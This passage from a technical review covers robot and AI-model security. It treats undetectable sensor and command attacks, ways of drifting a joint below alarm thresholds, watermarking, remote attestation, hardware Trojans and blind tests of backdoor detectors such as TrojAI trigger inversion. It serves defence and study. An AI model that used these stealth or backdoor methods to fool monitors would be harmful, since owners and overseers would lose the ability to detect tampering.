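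Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave the exact condition for an attack to be undetectable. They call an attack undetectable if the same readings could have come from the system without an attack, starting from some possible state. They proved that this happens exactly when the attack excites only the system's zero dynamics, meaning motion that leaves no trace in the outputs. Without noise, the extra motion x must satisfy

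xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buᵃₖ and 0 = Cxₖ + yᵃₖ

at every step. Because the system is linear, this motion adds to the ordinary motion without changing any reading. In the joint example, the attacker's correction keeps the second equation true. An accurate camera adds another row to that equation, one the attacker can't correct, and the row holds only if the extra motion is zero.

The theorem also lets an engineer calculate how many state variables and readings an attacker would have to tamper with to avoid detection. For the joint, the minimum is one. If a sensor reads 0.3 radian too high from the moment the robot starts, its readings match every later prediction in this model, because the monitor is not given the true starting angle. With the camera installed, the attacker has to shift two readings.

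Some monitors check only whether readings taken at the same time agree with each other, without using A to connect one moment to the next. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that such a monitor can't detect any attack that acts only on the motion. Suppose a joint has two untampered angle sensors and the attacker alters only the motor command. Both sensors read 0.3 radian, so a check for agreement finds nothing wrong. A monitor that tracks the motion raises an alarm because the controller didn't order the joint to move.

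These theorems assume an attacker who knows the whole model and the true state at all times. Few real intruders know that much, so an attack that is possible in theory may be hard to carry out.

### How thresholds limit the damage

Noise makes attacks harder to detect because small falsifications look like ordinary error. Suppose the attacker can alter only the joint's reported angle, but can read the true angle and knows how the filter works. The attacker chooses each false reading to keep the residual just below the threshold. Each false reading shifts the filter's estimate slightly, and the controller moves the real joint the other way to compensate.

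The table shows how fast the joint would drift if the residual normally had a standard deviation of 0.01 radian, the filter corrected its estimate by a fifth of each residual, and the sensor produced ten readings a second.

| Alarm rule | Largest steady residual without an alarm | Drift per step | Time to drift 1 radian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading alone, 1% false alarms | 2.58 standard deviations | 0.0052 radian | 19 seconds |
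| Each reading alone, 0.1% false alarms | 3.29 standard deviations | 0.0066 radian | 15 seconds |
| Last ten readings together, 1% false alarms | 1.52 standard deviations | 0.0030 radian | 33 seconds |

The attacker who controlled both the command and the reading needed only ten steps, or one second. Having to stay below a threshold slows the damage an attacker can do, but a tighter limit brings more false alarms or requires a longer memory.

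Hashemi and colleagues call this a zero-alarm attack. An operator might notice it because the usual false alarms stop. They also describe a "hidden attack" that raises alarms at exactly the normal rate. The threshold doesn't limit the size of the residuals that set off those alarms. If an owner dismisses 1% of readings as routine false alarms, the attacker can use that 1% to do damage of any size. Even zero-alarm attacks may do unlimited damage to a machine that is unstable without active control, such as a robot balancing on two wheels.

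*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) derives a limit on the damage an attack can do at a given level of secrecy. The limit holds for any detector, not only a threshold, provided that the attacker alters only commands and the system has no zero dynamics. Secrecy is described by a number ε such that, with the detection rate held above a fixed level, the false alarm probability of even the best detector shrinks no faster than e^(−εk) over k readings in the long run. Damage is the extra error in the filter's predictions. For one sensor, the extra squared error is at most δ − 1 times the residual's normal variance, where δ is the solution of δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ that is at least 1.

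If ε is 0.01, the best detector needs about 100 readings to reduce its false alarm probability by a factor of 2.7, and the extra error is at most 21% of the normal variance. If ε is 0.1, the detector needs only ten readings for the same reduction, and the extra error is at most 77% of the normal variance. At ε = 0, no detector does better than guessing, but the attacker can't do any damage. The drifting joint doesn't contradict this, because the attacker also falsified the readings in that case.

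### How long a robot stays safe under an undetected attack

Griffioen and colleagues asked how long a system can stay safe if an attacker alters every command and every reading. The attacker in their model is limited only by motor strength and the need to keep the detector's alarm probability below a chosen level.

The method puts an upper bound on a number that measures how far the attack could have pushed the system off course. Each step under attack multiplies the bound by at most γₐ, and each clean step multiplies it by γ. After k steps, of which Tₐ were under attack, the bound is the larger of 1 and γ^(k − Tₐ) × γₐ^(Tₐ). A separate calculation allows for random noise, so the final guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

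If γₐ is 1.1 and γ is 0.8, a cycle of two clean steps and two exposed ones multiplies the bound by 0.77, so the effects of the attack don't build up. With two clean steps and eight exposed ones, the factor is 1.37 and the bound grows with every cycle.

Regularly reloading the control software from a trusted copy can create clean steps. This relies on a root of trust that the attacker can't reach. If the attacker has corrupted the control software, the guarantee also requires the state estimator and the detector to run somewhere protected.

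Griffioen and colleagues applied the method to a simulated laboratory system of four connected water tanks, with a reading every two seconds. Two clean steps followed by two exposed ones kept the water within 30 centimetres of its intended level with at least 99% probability. With eight exposed steps, the method could not guarantee this. No tank overflowed in 1,000 simulated runs with as much exposure as the bound allowed. The bound is deliberately cautious, so a system that exceeds it may still be safe.

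Robots can move faster than tanks fill. If the drifting joint became dangerous at 0.3 radians, it would reach that point in three steps. At ten steps a second, the owner would have to regain control every 0.3 seconds.

### Physical watermarking

In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks that the signal shows up in the sensor readings. Watermarking works well against a replay attack, in which an intruder records normal readings and plays them back while moving the robot. The controller can detect the replay because the recording contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

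*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why the signal has to be secret. Without the signal, an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the controller's rule can work out every command from the readings the sensor has already sent, and so invent a believable false history. When the signal is added, the attacker can't separate it from natural disturbances.

Detecting a replayed recording this way takes time. Suppose the controller's secret signal randomly moves the joint 0.002 radian one way or the other at each step, while natural disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01 radian. The monitor counts each reported movement as positive if it matches the signal's direction and negative if it doesn't, then averages them. The average is about 0.002 radian for an untampered sensor and about zero for a replayed recording. After 400 readings, or 40 seconds, the chance error in the average has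 fallen to 0.0005 radian, small enough to tell the two apart. Doubling the signal cuts the time to ten seconds but makes the joint shake more.

Watermarking fails against the attacker in the joint example. That attacker subtracts only the added drift from the true reading, so the reported reading still contains the full response to the secret signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, in linear systems, injecting a signal never makes an undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

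Moving target defence can help by keeping part of the machine's physics secret and changing it over time. If the joint moved 10% further per command than the attacker assumed, it would drift by 0.11 radian per step while the attacker subtracted only 0.10 from the reported angle. The reported angle would then rise by 0.01 radian per step, although the controller had ordered no movement. Both defences depend on secret random numbers, and an intruder who can read them can defeat either defence.

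### Escaping one detector or all of them

Researchers often call an attack "stealthy" when one particular detector misses it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a unified framework with a stricter term. An attack is "undetectable" only if it does not change the data available to the monitor.

A rule that checks each reading separately against a limit of 2.58 standard deviations misses a steady residual of 2.5. A monitor that averages 100 readings would catch it easily, because the average of 100 normal residuals is rarely more than 0.3 standard deviations from zero. No detector at the controller can catch the falsified joint, because the attack leaves no difference in the controller's data. Li and colleagues proved that, for linear systems, an attack is undetectable at the controller exactly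 when the falsified readings cancel the machine's response to the added commands.

The result changes if the monitor sits at the machine, where it has access to the commands that arrive and to the sensor readings before anyone alters them. Any attack that changes the machine's behaviour is then detectable in principle. At the drifting joint, a local monitor would receive a command to move further from zero when the controller's rule called for a move back. To detect the mismatch, it would need that rule and the intended position. This arrangement suits a robot whose controller is in another building and whose attacker is on the network between them, but it doesn't help if the attacker has replaced the joint's sensor.

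Li and colleagues also describe attacks on the monitor. An intruder can choose false commands and readings that leave the robot's motion unchanged but disturb the residual at the controller, setting off many false alarms. The owner might then stop a fleet that was moving normally, or start to ignore the alarms.

### Robots steered by neural networks

A linear model approximates a real arm only for small movements. When an arm turns 1 radian from horizontal, the turning force of gravity on its joint falls by 46%, but a linear model built around the horizontal position predicts no change. An attacker who relied on that model would correct the reported angle but might not correct the motor current, which would show the lighter load. With a more accurate model, the attacker could falsify the current too.

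A monitor can still compute residuals when a neural network chooses the commands. But the safe-time guarantee of Griffioen and colleagues assumes that each command is a fixed matrix multiplied by the estimated state, and Li and colleagues' check at the machine requires a known linear rule for the controller. A VLA model has neither, so the guarantee and the check don't apply to it.

Theory for nonlinear systems has dealt mainly with what attackers can do. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) notes that an attack designed for a linear system may fail to do damage, or to stay hidden, on a nonlinear one. It gives a condition under which an attacker can push a nonlinear system into an unsafe state without detection. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) does the same for machines that act on what they perceive, including those steered entirely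 by a neural network, and counts an attack as stealthy only if it evades every detector. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a robot that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

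## Prototypes that check code, weights and chips against a trusted copy

Comparing a robot's files with a trusted copy can expose a corrupted control model before the robot makes a harmful movement that a motion monitor would miss. Engineers have built prototypes that make this kind of comparison for firmware, running programs, weights, chips and motor wiring.

### From a fingerprint to a signed report

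The fingerprint of a file is normally a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number computed from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 hash function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model changes about half of those bits on average, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would take 30 seconds to hash OpenVLA's 15 gigabytes of weights.

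The owner still has to get the correct hash from someone trustworthy. Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The robot maker keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash of each release. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If the model already contained a backdoor when it was signed, the signature will still be valid.

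In secure boot, the robot checks signatures every time it starts. The chip maker permanently stores the first program in the chip's memory at the factory. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, which loads everything else, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the motor firmware and the weights. If a file has been altered, its check fails and startup stops. But secure boot still accepts an old release with a known flaw unless the robot also refuses outdated versions. It also gives a distant owner no evidence of which files the robot loaded.

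Measured boot provides that evidence. Before each stage starts the next one, it hashes the next stage and sends the hash to a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's register. It can only extend the register, using the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The table uses invented four-character values to show what happens when someone has altered the motor firmware.

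| Stage measured | Register with the good copy | Register with altered motor firmware |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0000 | 0000 |
| Boot loader | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Operating system | 15d4 | 15d4 |
| Motor firmware | a90b | 3f52 |
| Weights | c286 | 98b1 |

The TPM receives the altered firmware's hash before that firmware runs, and the firmware can't then return the register to a90b without finding an input that produces that value.

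Remote attestation delivers the result to the owner in four steps:

1. The owner's computer, called the verifier, sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the register value together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The robot returns the signed statement and a list of the individual hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recomputes the register from the list, and compares each hash with the trusted copy.

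The random number prevents an intruder from resending an old good report. The owner can see from the list which file changed. After every authorised update, the owner needs new reference hashes, or the whole fleet will fail the check. If the control model runs on a server, the server has to provide the attestation because the robot has no weights to measure.

Without a protected chip, corrupted software can report a false hash of itself. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for the study, in which a small controller in a vehicle hashed its own firmware and sent the result to a roadside computer. The paper notes that corrupted firmware could send the expected hash instead. Many of the small controllers in a robot also lack protected hardware, so an owner may receive reliable evidence about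 the main computer but only an unverified claim about a motor controller.

### Evidence that goes out of date

A start-up measurement describes the files as they were when the robot loaded them. An intruder who later exploits a software flaw can change a program or overwrite weights in memory without touching the stored files, so the TPM register keeps its good value until the robot restarts. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device later computes.

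More frequent measurement narrows this gap. The roadside computer used by Nikou and colleagues had a TPM and ran Linux software that hashes files during operation. A verifier collected new evidence every two seconds. This can reveal an altered file at the next measurement instead of the next restart, but it doesn't cover a change made only in memory.

The prototype decided whether to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. The vehicle and junction were simulated, but the computers and network were real. Over 50 trials without network congestion, decisions took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% took no more than about 559. The roadside computer refused a request if its own integrity evidence was older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. At worst, the evidence was two seconds old when the request arrived. With the decision time added, the vehicle had to send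 its request 2.56 seconds before reaching the junction, which is 78 metres away at 110 kilometres an hour. If the verifier collected evidence only every ten seconds, the longest interval allowed, the distance grew to 323 metres.

By the same calculation, a warehouse robot driving at two metres a second towards a door controlled by such a computer would have to send its request about 5 metres before the door if the evidence takes two seconds, and about 21 metres before it if the evidence takes ten.

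The design gives a different reason for each kind of refusal: a failed integrity check, evidence that was too old, or a decision that came too late. This could keep an owner from mistaking a slow network for tampering. But in the tests, the age limit for evidence equaled the time allowed for a decision, so any late decision counted as one based on old evidence, and the prototype never reported lateness separately. To report it separately when evidence is collected at regular intervals, the prototype would need an age limit longer than that time.

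The prototype's verifier ran on the same computer it was checking, so an intruder who had taken over that computer could suppress or ignore a bad verdict. Nikou and colleagues recommend putting the verifier on a separate machine, or having the traffic signal obtain the verdict independently before changing. In a robot, the equivalent would be a motor controller that blocks movement until it receives a fresh verdict from outside.

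### Recording what a program does

A running program jumps from one block of instructions to another. An intruder who exploits a memory flaw can divert a jump so that the program's unaltered instructions run in an order the developer never intended. The file doesn't change, so its hash still matches the trusted copy. In control-flow attestation, the device records the jumps, and a verifier compares them with the paths the program allows.

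The number of jumps is a serious obstacle. ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, makes more than 3.1 million recordable jumps a second. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that directly applying an existing recording method increased ArduCopter's running time by 522%, enough to stop the drone flying.

The ARI system divides the autopilot into isolated compartments. It records transfers between compartments, but records the program's detailed path only inside those the developer marks as critical, such as the controller that keeps the drone level. The isolation prevents code in an unrecorded compartment from quietly altering a critical one. ARI also records when the program enters and leaves each critical compartment, because a correct command at the wrong moment can destabilise a drone. A protected area of the processor signs the log, and a verifier replays it after the mission.

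Wang and colleagues tested ARI on three attacks against ArduCopter. In the first, they simulated jamming of the satellite navigation signal, which made steering commands run at irregular intervals. The recorded times showed the irregularity, and recording added 7.43% to the running time. In the second, a malicious message set a control parameter to 500, which made the drone crash when it turned. The log contained the abnormal value and the call that set it. In the third, a malformed waypoint diverted the program to the function that switches off the motors. ARI recorded that jump with an overhead of about 4.29%.

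These cases show that the log can contain the evidence, but they don't measure how often an unprepared owner would have it. The researchers planted the flaw used in the third attack and chose what to record with each attack in mind. In a separate study, 21 developers chose recording policies for three known types of attack, and 93.7% of their first attempts with the built-in policies worked. An owner facing an unknown attack would have to guess which compartments matter.

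The cost depended mainly on how much the policy recorded.

| System | Increase in running time across the tested policies |
|---|---|
| ArduCopter drone autopilot | 6.7% to 17.2% |
| ArduRover ground-vehicle autopilot | 9.5% to 15.4% |
| Syringe pump on a small microcontroller | 6.1% to 15.8% |
| Oxygen concentrator on the same microcontroller | 1.9% to 4.1% |

On a real quadcopter under the most demanding of these policies, each of the 22 regular tasks stayed within its time limit on average. Checking an hour of flight took up to 10.4 minutes on a workstation, so ARI is better suited to explaining an incident than to preventing one.

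In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten that delay by dividing the work. The vehicle checks short segments of the program's path and protects important variables, while a remote verifier does the more complete check. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, the added time stayed within real-time limits.

A related method, proof of execution, checks a single computation. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device runs a named function. The protected hardware then signs a statement that this function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* applies this method to neural networks on small devices.

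Neither method can detect a backdoor in the network itself. A neural network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications whether or not the trigger is in view, so a backdoored VLA model would produce a normal control-flow record. A proof of execution would correctly confirm that the backdoored weights produced the harmful movement. Detecting a substituted model requires checking the weights.

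### Checking the weights on the device

Hashing the weights at start-up is simple, but checking them repeatedly while the robot works is harder. The protected area on a typical small processor has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far less than a model with billions of weights needs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by enlarging the protected memory and checking a few layers at a time.

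Before delivery, the vendor adjusts each layer slightly so that certain secret inputs produce a hidden signature, called a watermark. While the model runs, a protected timer regularly triggers a check. The protected software chooses layers at random, copies them into its own memory, feeds them the secret inputs and looks for the watermark. If any part of the watermark is missing, the software raises an alert and resets the device.

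If a model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each round checks k, the probability that every altered layer escapes r rounds is

[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that a model has 32 layers and each round checks four. An attacker who replaced four layers would escape one round with a probability of 57%, but ten rounds with a probability of only 0.4%. Replacing a single layer is harder to catch. The attacker would escape ten rounds about 26% of the time, and the owner would need 35 rounds to bring that below 1%.

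Zhang and colleagues tested language models with 1 to 15 billion weights, roughly the size range of current VLA models. They recovered every watermark, and their method added 62 times less delay than the best earlier one. But they designed it to stop resellers from replacing a vendor's model with an unauthorised one, which is easier than finding a small malicious edit. The formula assumes that an altered layer always fails its check, but an attacker might edit a few weights and leave the watermark readable. Unlike a hash, a readable watermark shows only that a layer carries the vendor's signature, not that every bit is the same.

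AttestLLM's second safeguard blocks the model if its memory changes while it is running. This safeguard relies on an uncompromised operating system, which an owner worried about an intruder with full control of the robot's main computer can't assume.

### Robots that audit each other

Robots in a team can also check each other's behaviour by repeating their neighbours' calculations. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for teams in which an attacker has reprogrammed some members. It adds two small trusted microcontrollers, which cost about €3.16 each, to every robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. Their programs are 106 and 145 lines long, short enough for a person to check closely.

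The sensor chip passes each reading to the main computer and adds it to a chain of hashes, using the same rule as the TPM register. The motor chip does this for motor commands and radio messages. The main computer keeps the full log but can't remove or invent an entry without breaking the chain.

In the tests, each robot asked its neighbours for an audit every four seconds. An auditing neighbour recomputes the hashes to confirm that the log is complete. It then starts a copy of the robot's control program from the last approved state, feeds it the recorded sensor readings and messages, and compares the resulting commands with those in the log. If they match, the neighbour issues a token that expires after a set time.

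The motor chip shuts the robot down unless it holds enough fresh tokens from different neighbours. The required number is one more than the maximum number of compromised robots the owner expects. If the owner expects up to three, a robot needs four tokens, so at least one must come from an honest robot. Refusing an audit doesn't help an attacker, because the robot's old tokens expire.

A misbehaving robot therefore stops within one token lifetime, which must be longer than the interval between audits. With audits every four seconds, a robot moving at two metres a second could travel more than eight metres before it stopped. Gandhi and colleagues accept that the robot may crash in that time and suggest keeping the robots further apart.

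In one simulation, 25 robots moved as a group towards a destination. After 15 seconds, one compromised robot began to send false positions in the names of the others. Without the defence, the honest robots kept away from the destination until the run ended at 150 seconds. With the defence, the compromised robot soon lost its tokens and shut down, and the others reached the destination. The defence did not shut down any honest robots in any of the simulations.

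The overhead was small. The researchers timed each operation on a real wheeled robot's two chips and used the timings to calculate a worst-case load of 17.28% of the motor chip's processing time and 5.99% of the sensor chip's. Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second. The physical tests covered only the chips, so the evidence about how a whole team of robots would behave comes from simulation.

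RoboRebound would be hard to apply to robots with VLA models. Cameras produce far more data than its small chips can handle. The replay must also match the original output exactly, but large neural networks often give slightly different results on different processors. Each neighbour would need enough computing power to run another robot's model as well as its own. Even then, if the whole team received the same backdoored weights, the replay would reproduce the harmful movement and the neighbour would approve it.

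### Comparing a chip with its design

All of these checks depend on chips working as designed. A malicious change to a chip, called a hardware Trojan, could disable the chip on command or leak information. An examiner can look for one by removing the chip's layers, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design file.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested Trojan detection on four chips from successive generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for Trojans, and a second team tried to find every difference between the design files and the manufactured chips. According to Electronics For You, the second team found all the changes in the three older generations. It had difficulty at 28 nanometres because a tiny impurity could hide a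 whole row of standard cells, the small building blocks that carry out logical operations, along with any changes to them.

The searchers also flagged 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000. Even at this low rate, most alarms would be false if a chip had only a few real changes, and an expert would have to recheck each one. The processors that run large control models generally have much smaller features than 28 nanometres, so the results apply more directly to the older kinds of chip found in motor controllers and sensors.

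The comparison assumes that the design file contains no Trojan. If a supplier hid one in a ready-made circuit block before the layout was finished, the chip and the file would match. Designers can try to make later changes harder, for example by leaving little free space on the chip. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

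Removing a chip's layers destroys it, so an owner can examine only a sample. One chip may be enough if a factory made the same change to every chip in a production run. But if someone swapped the chips in only 10 of 10,000 robots, a random sample of 50 robots would have about a 5% chance of including at least one with an altered chip. A 95% chance would require destroying the chips of about 2,600 robots.

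### Finding a hidden circuit by its delay

An examiner can check a circuit without damaging it by measuring its power use, timing or leakage current and comparing the results with those of a good unit. Power is a poor clue on a robot's circuit board, because the motors' changing demand can mask the small amount an extra circuit uses. *Exploring Hardware Vulnerabilities in Robotic Actuators* (Jiménez Naharro, Gómez-Bravo and López de Ahumada Gutiérrez, 2025) used timing instead.

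Researchers hid a circuit in the cable between a controller and a commercial servomotor, a motor that turns to a commanded angle. The circuit could pass messages on, block them or change the commanded movement, and it could send the controller a normal-looking reply. Adding a device is easy because the communication protocol has no encryption and the motors connect in a chain that users can extend.

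The circuit had to receive a complete message before it could decide what to do and send the message on. It did the same with the motor's reply, and both steps added delay. The researchers recorded the normal range of times the motor took to begin its reply, then set an alarm for any reply outside that range. They sent 4,000 commands with the circuit in place and 4,000 without it.

| Command | Normal wait for a reply, in microseconds | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
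|---|---|---|---|
| Move the motor | 991 to 1,036 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Ask whether the motor is connected | 814 to 1,014 | 100% | 0.25% |
| Switch the motor's light on or off | 982 to 1,140 | 100% | 21.4% |

The light command produced too many false alarms, so the finished monitor used only the other two. During the tests, the hidden circuit passed every message on unchanged, so the method found a hardware backdoor while it was dormant.

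At a false alarm rate of 0.25%, a controller that checked the connection ten times a second would raise a false alarm about every 40 seconds, which would still be a nuisance in daily use. The owner could set the alarm to require three late replies in a row. If the errors were independent, false alarms would then occur about once every two and a half months. The hidden circuit would still trigger the alarm almost at once because it delayed every reply.

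Jiménez Naharro and colleagues tested one motor model under normal conditions, outside a working robot. The method requires a motor with very regular reply times and must be calibrated before anyone tampers with the cable. A circuit that added much less delay could keep reply times within the normal range.

### Seals, and attackers who hold the robot

Tamper-evident hardware makes it hard to open a device without leaving a mark. The simplest kind is a numbered seal across the joint of the robot's case, which the owner photographs on delivery and checks later. A broken seal shows that someone opened the case, but not what they did. Seals can't reveal tampering at the factory or with a cable that runs outside the case. Some protected chips sit inside a mesh of fine wires and erase their keys if anyone cuts it. The robot then can't produce a valid attestation, which alerts the owner.

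Circuit layout can also make tampering harder. In RoboRebound, the connections to the trusted chips run through a printed circuit board, so bypassing the chips requires soldering, which takes time and leaves traces. Gandhi and colleagues don't claim protection against an attacker with enough time and equipment, who could replace the board, or open the chips with acid and read the secret keys under an electron microscope. All robots in a team share the same keys, so an attacker who broke into one robot could forge tokens for the rest. A separate key for each robot would limit the damage but make audits more complicated.

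Other prototypes have the same limit. Nikou and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the source of the evidence, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can manipulate the protected part of the processor. If that assumption fails, an attacker who extracts the signing key can make a corrupted robot produce a report that shows no tampering.

Physical access can also let an attacker read the model's weights. According to *Tessera* (2026), attacks that read a device's memory chips directly are well documented on consumer hardware. In the paper's own experiment, software recovered all the weights of three small neural networks from the memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer made for robots and similar machines, without exploiting any flaw. An attacker could use the weights to make a backdoored copy that otherwise behaves like the original. *Tessera* proposes keeping the weights encrypted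 in main memory and decrypting them only inside the chip that runs the network.

Attestation therefore protects much better against a network intruder than against a dishonest repair workshop that keeps the robot for a week. After such a repair, an owner with serious doubts would have to replace the board that holds the root of trust and reload the firmware and weights from the trusted copy, because the old board's signature could no longer prove that the robot was untampered.

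## Blind tests of backdoor detectors on trained models

A fingerprint check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the manufacturer signed them, so an examiner has to study the model itself. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, the programme behind the report by Reese and colleagues. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started TrojAI in 2020. The evaluators planted backdoors by practical methods such as data poisoning and did not use the provably undetectable kind.

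### How TrojAI tested detectors

In each round, evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories trained a set of networks and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the networks, labeled as clean or backdoored, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each secret network contained a backdoor. NIST ran the software on its own machines, with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect a suspect network by hand. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and saw their scores on a public leaderboard. A second secret set showed whether they were merely tuning their software to the first.

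IARPA wanted software that could check a model before deployment. The programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, said the researchers assumed they had access to the weights, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. An owner whose robot takes its movement commands from a model in somebody else's cloud therefore couldn't use most of these detectors.

The first networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. Later triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the evaluators also put the polygon on other signs during training and left their labels correct. Some triggers tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. In networks that locate objects, a trigger could hide a single object. For example, a patch on a zebra hid that zebra but not the rest of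 the herd. The same kind of backdoor in a warehouse robot could stop it from detecting a person wearing a marked jacket.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in a network's weights, without running the network on any input. Suppose a network sorts parcels into five categories, and a trigger sends any parcel to the fifth. That category has to accept a far wider range of internal features than the others, so its row of weights in the last layer tends to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test divides the gap between the two largest sums by the whole range. If the five sums are 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 13.2, the result is 2.8 / 3.4, or 0.82, which is above the usual limit of 0.71 for five values. A trigger that works only on parcels from one category may not leave such a clear trace.

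More general detectors learn what the traces look like from networks already known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, the software computes statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weights and their spread, along with singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers. One version had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on malware detectors and 0.95 on question-answering models, but only 0.75 on object detectors from February 2023.

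A simpler method classifies a model directly from its weights. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, rescales the differences, and picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within those blocks. The final score is a weighted sum of those 1,000 values, converted to a probability. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applied this method to two public contests, TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

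The two contests show that detection depends heavily on a model's starting weights. The image classifiers in the 2022 challenge started from random weights, whereas many TrojAI networks started from the same public models. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. In two networks trained from different random starts, weights at the same position therefore serve unrelated functions, and an examiner learns little by comparing them. Sorting each block of weights by size removes the dependence on position.

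| Networks | ROC-AUC, original order | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI 2022, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI 2022, Vision Transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting discards useful information when networks derive from the same base model. VLA models usually do, which helps an examiner who knows which public base model the developer started from.

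Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the method got worse at detecting backdoors as networks grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to stand out. The researchers caution that larger networks also produce more features, so the detector needs more training examples, and that different network designs aren't strictly comparable. An owner who wanted to train such a detector for OpenVLA would need many clean and backdoored versions of the model.

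### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an input that would activate the backdoor. For an image classifier, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take some clean images of one category and choose another category as the suspected target.
2. Start with an arbitrary patch, described by a mask m and a pattern p. The mask is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, saying how far the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)x + mp.
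3. Calculate how a slight change in each number of m and p would affect the network's confidence in the target category. Adjust them all to raise the confidence while keeping the mask small, and repeat many times.
4. Try the finished patch on other images. If a small patch sends most of them to the target category, flag the network.

The size limit matters because a large enough patch will fool any network. The reconstructed patch can look different from the attacker's trigger, as long as it exploits the same weakness.

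The search is slow because the examiner doesn't know which categories the attacker chose, and a network with 43 categories has 1,806 ordered pairs to consider. One TrojAI team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by taking turns among the candidates and giving more time to those whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors are even harder to scan, since the patch could affect any of the many boxes the network draws. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per network on average, while the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from a Purdue University team, dropped unpromising boxes early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

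Text adds another difficulty because a word, unlike a pixel's color, can't be changed slightly. Two of the Purdue team's methods replaced the unknown trigger word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary, adjusted the proportions, and looked for the words that ended up with the largest shares. The first method, PICCOLO, had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers.

The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in four rounds.

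| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The first object-detection round used two network designs and a single dataset, so the published networks available for training a classifier were much like the secret ones. The second round mixed datasets and designs, and the linear method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Trigger inversion still worked well because it tests what each network does rather than how its weights compare with those of other networks. It also gives the owner a candidate trigger to show the supplier, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

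### Agents that choose their own movements

In four rounds, the networks controlled simulated agents, which were the closest TrojAI came to a robot's control model. The evaluators trained these networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and the network's weights are adjusted so that the agent earns more of a numerical reward. To plant a backdoor, they rewarded different behavior when the trigger was present.

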